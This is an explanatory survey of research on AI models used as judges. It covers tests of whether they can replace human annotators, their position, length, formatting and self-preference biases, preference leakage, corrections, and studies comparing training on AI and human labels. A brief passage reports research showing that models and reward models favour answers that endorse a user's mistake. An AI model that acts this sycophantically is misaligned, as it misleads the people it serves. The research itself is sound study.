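A developer can't tell from any of these rates whether agreement is high enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a yes-or-no test that compares the judge with each human annotator in turn.

Suppose three people and an AI judge label 100 pairs. The researchers set aside one person, Ana, and check on each pair whether she or the judge better matches the other two people. Say the judge does better on 15 pairs, Ana does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good on 80 pairs and Ana on 85, which puts the judge five percentage points behind.

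The test allows the judge to be somewhat worse because its labels are cheaper. The suggested margin is 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The judge beats Ana if the data show, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, that it is behind by less than the margin:

t = (points behind − margin) / standard error

The judge beats Ana if she is an expert, because t is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.059, or −2.5, but not if she is a crowdworker, because t is then only −0.8. The researchers repeat the comparison for the other two annotators, correct for having run several tests, and pass the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

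Oddly, the same judge can replace an expert more easily than a crowdworker. The margin is larger for experts because they cost more, so a developer who hired experts for their accuracy should probably set a smaller one.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset behind the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. GPT-4o failed there even though it agreed with the majority 68% of the time. The sample provided little evidence, because people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.49 and most comparisons had just two human labels. The failure shows only that these data couldn't justify replacing a person with GPT-4o, not that GPT-4o was a bad judge.

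Whether a model passed also depended on the question. For images of skin lesions, every model the team could test passed on questions about color, such as how many colors a lesion had, but did poorly on questions about symmetry and border.

Many preference datasets can't use the original test because it requires the same annotators to label every item, and the pool of crowdworkers changes. Omar and colleagues therefore built a version that replaces one of three human labels with a model's. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. On MultiPref, alpha among human annotators is 0.28, so disagreement is 0.72 and the largest allowed drop in alpha is about 0.07.

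Eighteen models were tested on up to 20 datasets each, and 35% of the 201 combinations passed. When each model used the prompt that worked best for it, 47% passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The test worked as it should on one image dataset with known correct labels, where it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

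Models also fail on some tasks where people clearly share a standard. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement (alpha) among three people was 0.90, and swapping in the best model cut it to 0.61. On persuasiveness, swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.06, which implies that Gemini matched people no better than chance. Gemini is among the strongest judges on chat and correctness, so good results on those tasks don't carry over to others.

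Trying many prompts makes it easier to find one that passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to grading students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human grader. But only 42% of all the combinations passed, so one chosen without testing is more likely to fail than pass.

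### Whether to trust a single verdict

A judge that passes such a test still gets some cases wrong, and the test can't identify which ones. Asking several judges and trusting the verdict when they agree can also fail. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) describes a pair from Chatbot Arena on which all 17 judges picked one answer and the user had picked the other.

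Their method, called SCUR, gives each verdict a risk score without using any human labels. It combines three warning signs. The first is a panel with no clear overall preference. Another is a judge whose confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict. The last is a verdict that shifts when the answers swap places or the rubric changes its wording. Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and

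risk = 1 − [(1 − ambiguity) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity)]^(1/3)

The unanimous verdict had middling percentiles for ambiguity (0.65) and mismatch (0.48), but it was among the most sensitive to changes in the dataset. Its risk score was 0.97, so the method would have sent it to a person.

The panel's majority vote differed from the user's choice on 34% of all the Chatbot Arena pairs in the test. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it differed on 19.5%, compared with 22% for the best simpler method. That implies a rate of about 49% in the riskier half, no better than a coin toss. The method is good at finding verdicts to discard but less good at finding ones to rely on, since the panel still disagreed with the user on about a fifth of the safer half.

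An AI judge's stated confidence can't replace checking its labels against human ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 give a probability with each verdict on RewardBench, and 41% of its wrong verdicts came with a probability of at least 90%.

### When the human labels are the problem

All of these studies use human labels as the standard, but those labels can be unreliable too. The students in the UltraFeedback check matched each other less than 60% of the time. Omar and colleagues used datasets of people's preferences between generated outputs, and in most of them agreement between people (alpha) was below 0.2. It was 0.12 for one set of image comparisons and 0.04 for a set of video comparisons. When people agree this little, matching a human label is very weak evidence that an AI label is good. The researchers advise against running their test when alpha is below 0.2, because a model that labels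 at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1.

Disagreement among people also puts a ceiling on the judge's score. If a person picks the better answer with probability h and the judge does so with probability j, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

On MT-Bench, people agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties were excluded, which corresponds to a human accuracy, h, of 0.89. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a person only 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, which gives a judge accuracy, j, of 0.94. By this calculation, GPT-4 was more accurate than the people whose labels served as the standard.

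Some direct evidence shows that AI judges can be right when the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues had a team member recheck disputed items without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. In a sample of 240 short factual answers, GPT-6 and a cheaper judge both disagreed with the benchmark's label on 26 of the rechecked items, and the label was wrong on 24 of those. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's score on the sample from 87% to 98%. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning when it had disagreed with them. The participants found the reasoning reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time, although some may have been swayed by how fluent the argument was.

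But the objection doesn't excuse every mismatch. On Cui and colleagues' reasoning tasks, GPT-4 gave one of their models fewer ties and more losses than the students did. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the result closely matched the students' votes. Averages can conceal such errors. In the same check, GPT-4 gave that model an average win rate of 67% over three benchmarks, and people gave it 64%. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the human figure on one benchmark and 15 points higher on another.

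Agreement also depends on the type of question. In *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare generated videos using a few still frames. It agreed with crowdworkers on which videos were harmful, but its agreement on which was better was low and moved closer to chance as the number of frames increased. The alpha of 0.04 on another video dataset suggests that people may not share a standard for the better video. Matters of taste like this may have no correct label, and a judge that follows the majority will look reliable even if its labels don't match anyone else's preferences. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

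The calculation that favors GPT-4 on MT-Bench also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the humans' errors, which is probably too generous. A crowdworker who spends half a minute on two long answers may judge them by length and confident tone. An AI judge that uses the same criteria will often agree with that worker even when both are wrong. Contractors who secretly took their labels from a chatbot would also inflate agreement. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that people and the model share. To find one, researchers need pairs where they already know which answer is better, or where they have changed only a feature that shouldn't matter.

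## Systematic biases found in AI judges

Researchers test an AI judge for a particular bias by changing only a feature that shouldn't matter in a pair of answers, such as which answer comes first. If the verdicts shift in a consistent direction, the judge is biased.

Order bias is the easiest to test for because swapping two answers doesn't change their content. Length and formatting biases are harder to test for because rewriting an answer may also change its quality. A judge's preference for its own answers is harder still, because changing the author also means changing the answer.

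### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed the two answers to three AI judges in both orders. The answers were so similar that people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and picked whichever answer came first 30% of the time. Claude v1 picked whichever came first 75% of the time, partly because it favored the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants lowered that figure to 11%.

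*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges for position bias in March and April 2026. It showed them every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. That gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, but 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off, so the figures may differ in normal use.

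A judge with a small average position bias can still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because it may favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. On the advertising comparisons in *LLMAdBench*, swapping the answers changed 21% to 32% of the verdicts from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over six rating dimensions. Opus had the highest rates of the three, although its average bias in the other study was almost zero.

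Some verdicts change by chance when the order of the answers is swapped. If a judge picks answer X with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to four older families of open-weight judges. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%, so the order must have influenced them.

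The direction of position bias also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, its verdict depended on their order in 908 pairs. It chose the second position in 794 of those pairs and the first position in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position. A developer therefore can't measure one judge's bias and apply the same correction to another.

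The order of the items in a rubric can also change which answer scores highest, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026). For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in that study, the top answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

### Length and formatting

In an early test of length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list before the original, adding length but no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

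Two recent studies reach different conclusions about whether AI judges still favor longer answers. Norman's team found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of its 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length and found that three of five judges clearly preferred the longer versions. Each preference score in the table is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer (or formatted) version minus the share on which it chose the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

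| Judge | Correlation of verdict with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer version (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Both studies tested these five models, so the disagreement must come from how they tested them. Norman's team used answers as the models wrote them, in which length varies along with everything else that affects quality. A correlation near zero on such answers doesn't show how a judge would treat padding. Soumik tested that more directly by using expanded answers, though some of the expansions may have added useful explanation. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five judges chose the complete one at least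 88% of the time.

The last column of the table compares plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the five AI judges strongly preferred the markdown. The markdown could really be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

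Newer judges can be swayed by the appearance of evidence. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source names and citation markers to one of two answers with the same content. The judges could call a tie, which was the correct verdict. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source names alone had much more influence than added text, so extra length didn't explain the effect. In their explanations, the judges often described the version with citations as better supported or easier to verify.

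### A judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that AI judges and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers declined to call the higher win rates a bias because they had little data and the judges also favored some other models.

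Later studies try to separate a preference for oneself from poor judgment. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and calculated

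self-preference = probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing the other model's

On general chat questions, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 points of that remained after subtracting the effect of the judge's uncertainty. Across replications of earlier experiments, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference may grow with model size. Qwen 2.5 32B chose its own inferior answers less often, 22.3% of the time, but 11.9 points of that were self-preference.

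Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor answers from their own model family by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. Gemma's answers scored 0.543 with a Gemma judge and 0.459 with the other three, where 1 means winning every comparison. All four families had an advantage of this kind, ranging from 0.034 to 0.084. A simpler comparison of how one judge treats different families would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

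An AI judge may favor answers from its own model family partly because their wording is familiar. The judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token in an answer from its own family as to a token in another family's answer. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Self-preference seems to persist in newer models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't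 know whose selections they were scoring, but labeling selections as the judge's own raised their scores, whoever had made them. The two results are consistent if judges respond both to a familiar style and to explicit labels.

In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same contest between coding agents built on those two models. Both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent, and changing the judge moved the scores by only about 4% of the full range.

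### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model it has never been part of, if that model learned from the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. One model, the generator, writes training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge related to the generator then overrates the student. They study three relationships between the generator and the judge:

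- **Same model:** one model writes the data and judges the student.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes from one developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's output. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

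The calculation compares each student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judged, but only 36.8% when Gemini judged, which left Gemini's student with 63.2%.

GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

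preference leakage score: (19.9% + 16.9%) / 2 = 18.4%

The two judges differed by 18.3 percentage points, and each picked its own student as the winner. The score can't show how much each judge contributed to the difference. A human check of 100 questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least. This fits the other scores, which averaged 16% to 28% for pairings with Gemini and were close to zero for GPT-4o with Llama.

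The next table gives average scores over both benchmarks for Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers. For the inheritance test, the trained students wrote answers for a second generation of students, and the original teachers judged that second generation.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
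| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The advantage judges gave their students barely weakened over a generation of models, so a developer may have to trace training data back several steps to find its source. It also grew with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. The judges recognized their students' answers little better than chance, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a separate test, using another model to rewrite the answers and remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pairing from 17.5% to 9.0%.

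Preference labels leaked much less than full answers. The leakage score was 5.2% when the generators only labeled pairs for DPO, compared with 23.6% when models imitated their full answers. This is reassuring for recipes that use AI judges only for labels, although the result comes from one pair of teachers. Recipes that also use a strong model's answers as the chosen responses may fall in between.

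Even a small bias matters when many developers depend on the same few judges. OpenAI's models labeled much of the data in the main open recipes, and they also judge popular benchmarks. When the same judge is used for training and evaluation, as in the rubric experiments by Gunjal's team, its bias skews both in the same direction, so the error looks like an improvement in the trained model.

If training only made a model format its answers in markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score of +0.76 as a judge would correspond to a win rate of (1 + 0.76) / 2, or 88%, over the old version, counting ties as half a win. The win rate among people would probably be closer to the 57% in Soumik's small test. Switching to another company's judge might not reveal the mistake, since four of the five judges Soumik tested share the preference.

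Evidence from public leaderboards is limited so far. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, with rankings on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on text from an OpenAI model, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Whether human labels have less bias

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as having high noise and low bias, and AI labels as the reverse. The claim about noise holds up fairly well. People often disagree about chat answers, while the 16 AI judges that Norman's team reran at temperature zero had an average test-retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench. Much of this consistency comes from the temperature setting, though. In earlier studies that Norman's team cites, judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little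 as 70% of the time at temperature one.

Reliability is also a poor sign of a judge's quality, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.99, and the worst position bias.

The claim that human labels have low bias is much weaker. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that ordinary RLHF reward models learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models can also favor bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". A reward model trained on human choices can learn such a bias whenever people choose the longer or livelier answer slightly more often.

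A confident tone misleads people too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write more and less assertive answers and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that answers in existing human preference data were more likely to win if they matched the user's views. In further tests, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

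Whether human labels count as biased depends on what the developer wants from them. People's shared taste for flattery is part of what the labels should capture if the aim is to predict which answer people will choose, but it is a consistent error if the aim is a correct or useful answer.

Lambert's rule therefore works best for tastes that differ from person to person and fails for tastes that most people share. AI judges may have learned some of those shared tastes from human preference data. An AI judge's biases are at least cheaper to find than a human's, because a developer can have it judge many versions of the same pairs.

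### Corrections and their price

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and recording a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict discards any real preference on those pairs. With the judges in Awuni's study, more than half the comparisons would become ties. Showing each pair once in a random order requires no extra calls and turns consistent position bias into label noise.

Soumik combined order reversal with a general rubric and step-by-step reasoning. This raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for the other three judges. Improving the procedure helped more than using a more expensive judge, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at 1.5 cents.

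To reduce length bias, developers can compare only answers of similar length, as Olmo 3 did for its chat pairs, or estimate statistically what the verdict would be if the lengths were equal. Both methods risk penalizing answers that are longer because they are more complete. Developers can also remove the length signal inside a reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this on school math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. One Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute favored short solutions, and picked the correct one 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. Removing the length signal raised accuracy on wordy correct solutions to 76% and left accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. An older model, DeBERTa, favored long solutions. After the same correction, it did slightly worse than guessing on both kinds, so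 it had apparently been judging by little except length.

Panels of judges cost several times as much as a single judge, and they help only if the members have different biases. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's mix of model families from an equal weighting altered 18.5% of the outcomes. A balanced panel reduces the effect of a judge's preference for its own family, but the panel will still favor markdown if most of its members do.

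The simplest correction is to tell the judge to ignore the irrelevant feature, but this sometimes has no effect. When Li and colleagues warned GPT-4 against favoring related models, their measure of its bias went from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting the verdicts lowered it to 7.3, but this required a set of human-labeled examples.

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues showed that such instructions can also overcorrect, leading judges to call a tie when one answer is better. They built 100 pairs of answers to questions that require several linked facts. Both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step in the reasoning, and two annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially chose the plain answer in nearly all of them. When the prompt told it to put correctness first, the figure fell to 71.5%, and the rest became ties. Under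 the strictest prompt, which required a tie if the answers were equally correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the plain answer 11% to 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 2% of the time.

Ordinary checks would have missed this loss, because the strict prompts had eliminated the preference for citations and the judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. A developer who looked only at those results would conclude that the correction had worked. They would then lose the preference labels for pairs with moderate differences in quality, because a tie has no chosen answer to train on.

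Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the task into two calls. The first turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing steps, and the second compares the records. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time. Part of that success may come from the first call, since listing missing steps is some of the judging. The method costs more than five times as much as a single call, or about two cents per comparison with GPT-5.5. For 100,000 pairs that is roughly $2,000, far less than human labels cost.

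## Models trained on AI labels compared with models trained on human labels

A biased AI judge can still help produce a good assistant, because users only interact with the trained model. To measure how labeling errors affect that model, researchers train two copies in the same way, one on human labels and one on AI labels, and compare them. On summaries and ordinary conversation, the two copies usually perform about equally well. But most of the human labels in these experiments came from people who just read two answers and picked one. People who check the answers first seem to produce much better training data.

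### Google's three tasks

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For human labels, they used 92,000 comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had published and more than 40,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published for each kind of dialogue. The large PaLM 2 model then labeled the same pairs. The team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each reward model to train a separate copy of the extra-small PaLM 2.

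Three human raters judged each test item. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the answers without ties. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy to the second, before and after correcting for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs. starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
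| Human labels vs. starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The uncorrected differences between models trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels were not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, raters marked 88% of answers as harmless for the model trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. As in Anthropic's Constitutional AI test, some of that advantage may arise because the raters judged harm differently from the people who wrote the training labels.

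The length correction matters because both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. The team fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the results for summaries of equal length. The correction removed more than half of both policies' leads over the starting model.

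Reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices held back from training more accurately than those trained on AI labels. Their accuracy was 79.3% for summaries, 76.0% for helpful dialogue and 72.1% for harmless dialogue, compared with 74.2%, 67.8% and 69.7% for the models trained on AI labels. A likely reason this advantage didn't carry over to the policies is that the held-back choices came from the same pool of labelers as the training labels. A reward model can learn those labelers' particular habits, which raises its test accuracy but doesn't lead to answers that other people like better.

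It is also unclear how much the quality of the AI labels mattered. With a detailed prompt and a written rationale, the judge agreed with people on 78.0% of summaries, compared with 76.1% for a short prompt. Raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt to the one trained with the short prompt 59% of the time (55% after the length correction). But when the extra-small PaLM 2 did the labeling, agreement dropped to 62.7%, and the policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time. At equal length its win rate was 59%, the same as with the large judge. These results are hard to reconcile, though chance may explain part of the discrepancy. Differences of a few points between evaluations don't mean much, since what appears to be the same recipe beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in the test of prompts.

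Training on both human and AI labels did no better than training on human labels alone. The policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained only on human labels, and raters had no significant preference between the two. In this experiment, though, the AI labeled pairs that people had already labeled. The team suggests other ways to combine the labels, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers.

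When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended its summaries with a question that wasn't in the post. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

These results come from a small model, short texts and ordinary raters. The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither AI nor human labels improved meaningfully on the starting model once they corrected for length. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

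### Judging answers or writing them

Both of Google's policies started from the same model, so the experiment compares the labels fairly. It doesn't show whether judging was the best use of the stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested the alternative of having the stronger model write answers for the weaker one to imitate.

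Many open models at the time were trained in two steps, first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from GPT-4. The second step brought large improvements, which developers credited to AI feedback. But only the second step used GPT-4, the stronger model, which could also explain the improvements.

To separate the two effects, Sharma and colleagues took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. They first trained each model to imitate example answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest. GPT-4 also judged the finished models. When GPT-3.5 had written the example answers, preference training raised the win rate by more than ten points for nearly every base model.

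The researchers then dropped the preference labels and had the models imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. This worked at least as well as the two-step method. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and labeled the pairs, the preference step added little or nothing. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 produced the same pattern.

The paper illustrates a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitation moves the student straight to the teacher's level, while preference training only reweights what the student already writes:

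new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

With β at 0.1, scoring 0.2 higher than an ordinary answer multiplies an excellent answer's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. If the student originally wrote the excellent answer 100 times less often than the ordinary one, it will still write it about 14 times less often after training. A smaller β would increase the shift toward the excellent answer, but it would also make the student exploit errors in the learned scores.

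This explanation fits the toy problem better than the real experiments, where each pair contained one answer from the student and one from the teacher, so good answers were available to learn from. Another weakness is that the team used the same model as critic and evaluator, to give preference training the best chance of doing well. But preference leakage is much stronger when students imitate the judge's answers than when they only train on its labels, so the measured advantage of imitation is probably somewhat inflated.

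A stronger teacher can't explain every gain from AI feedback either. In one of Google's tests of direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used the same checkpoint as the judge for helpful dialogue and as the policy's starting point, and raters still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Preference training also improved the reasoning version of Olmo 3 after imitating the same strong model had stopped helping.

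Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People can prefer a thorough answer that they wouldn't or couldn't write themselves, so their comparisons contain information that human-written examples lack. Writing isn't harder than judging in this way for a language model, and judging can take more compute because the model has to process both answers.

### When people prefer worse answers

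The raters in Google's main comparison chose the summary or reply they liked better. Li and colleagues at Tencent found that a model can improve on this measure while its answers get worse. Their study shows what can go wrong with AI labels on tasks that have right and wrong answers, but they didn't train a model on human labels for comparison, so it can't show that human labels would have worked better.

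The policy was a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with extra training in Chinese and English. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the pairs, and people checked 500 labels in each main category. The improved method checked math and multiple-choice answers against known solutions. It always ranked a correct answer above a wrong one and left pairs of wrong answers unlabeled. The AI judge compared the reasoning only when both answers were correct.

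| Task | Accuracy of basic AI labels | Accuracy with known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% (method unchanged) |
| Math | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 57% | 57% (method unchanged) |
| All | 59% | 68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the basic labels were no more accurate than random guessing. According to the team, GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to favor detail and style when it couldn't identify the correct answer.

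People compared the trained policy with its starting point on 240 prompts. They also marked whether each answer was satisfactory, which required it to be honest, harmless and helpful. With the basic labels, the policy won 58% of the comparisons, but the number of satisfactory answers fell from 151 to 140, and then to 131 later in training. With the improved labels, the policy won 57% of the comparisons and gave 156 satisfactory answers.

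Two examples show how this happened. When asked what a $25 haircut costs with a 15% tip, the starting model correctly answered $28.75. The trained policies gave the same answer and added the calculation, so they won. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave the line. The policy trained on basic labels quoted much more of the poem and added a long, partly inaccurate interpretation.

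A difference of 11 answers in 240 is weak evidence, and the improved labels' gain of five could easily be chance. But automatic benchmarks support the finding that the basic labels made the policy worse. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, math and programming had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the basic labels but was still 47.3 with the improved ones. The reward model's scores kept rising throughout. Oddly, only the basic labels improved results on GSM8K, a test of school math. Better labels for one kind of task seem to have kept the policy stable overall without making it better at that task.

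GPT-3.5-Turbo is a very weak judge by current standards. The best judges now pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time on hard problems, so they should cause much less of this damage. The team expected a better judge to reduce the damage but not eliminate it, because no judge checks every detail of a long answer. Human labelers who don't check details would have the same weakness.

### Later comparisons with human labels

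Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the comparison in *RLTHF* with a stronger judge and DPO. They used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, as Google had. They also tested two mixtures in which people labeled 6% of the dialogue pairs or 7% of the summary pairs and GPT-4o labeled the rest. The table gives the win rate against the starting model, as evaluated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

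| Labels | Anthropic dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The results for summaries match Google's, with human labels ahead by one point. On dialogue, training on GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement, while training on human labels helped. The way the two teams divided the data may explain the difference. In Anthropic's dataset, the better answer is sometimes the more helpful one and sometimes the safer one. Google treated helpfulness and safety as separate tasks, with a different prompt and reward model for each. A judge that labels both together must determine which standard applies to each pair.

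To find suspicious pairs, the team trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and calculated, for each pair,

gap = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

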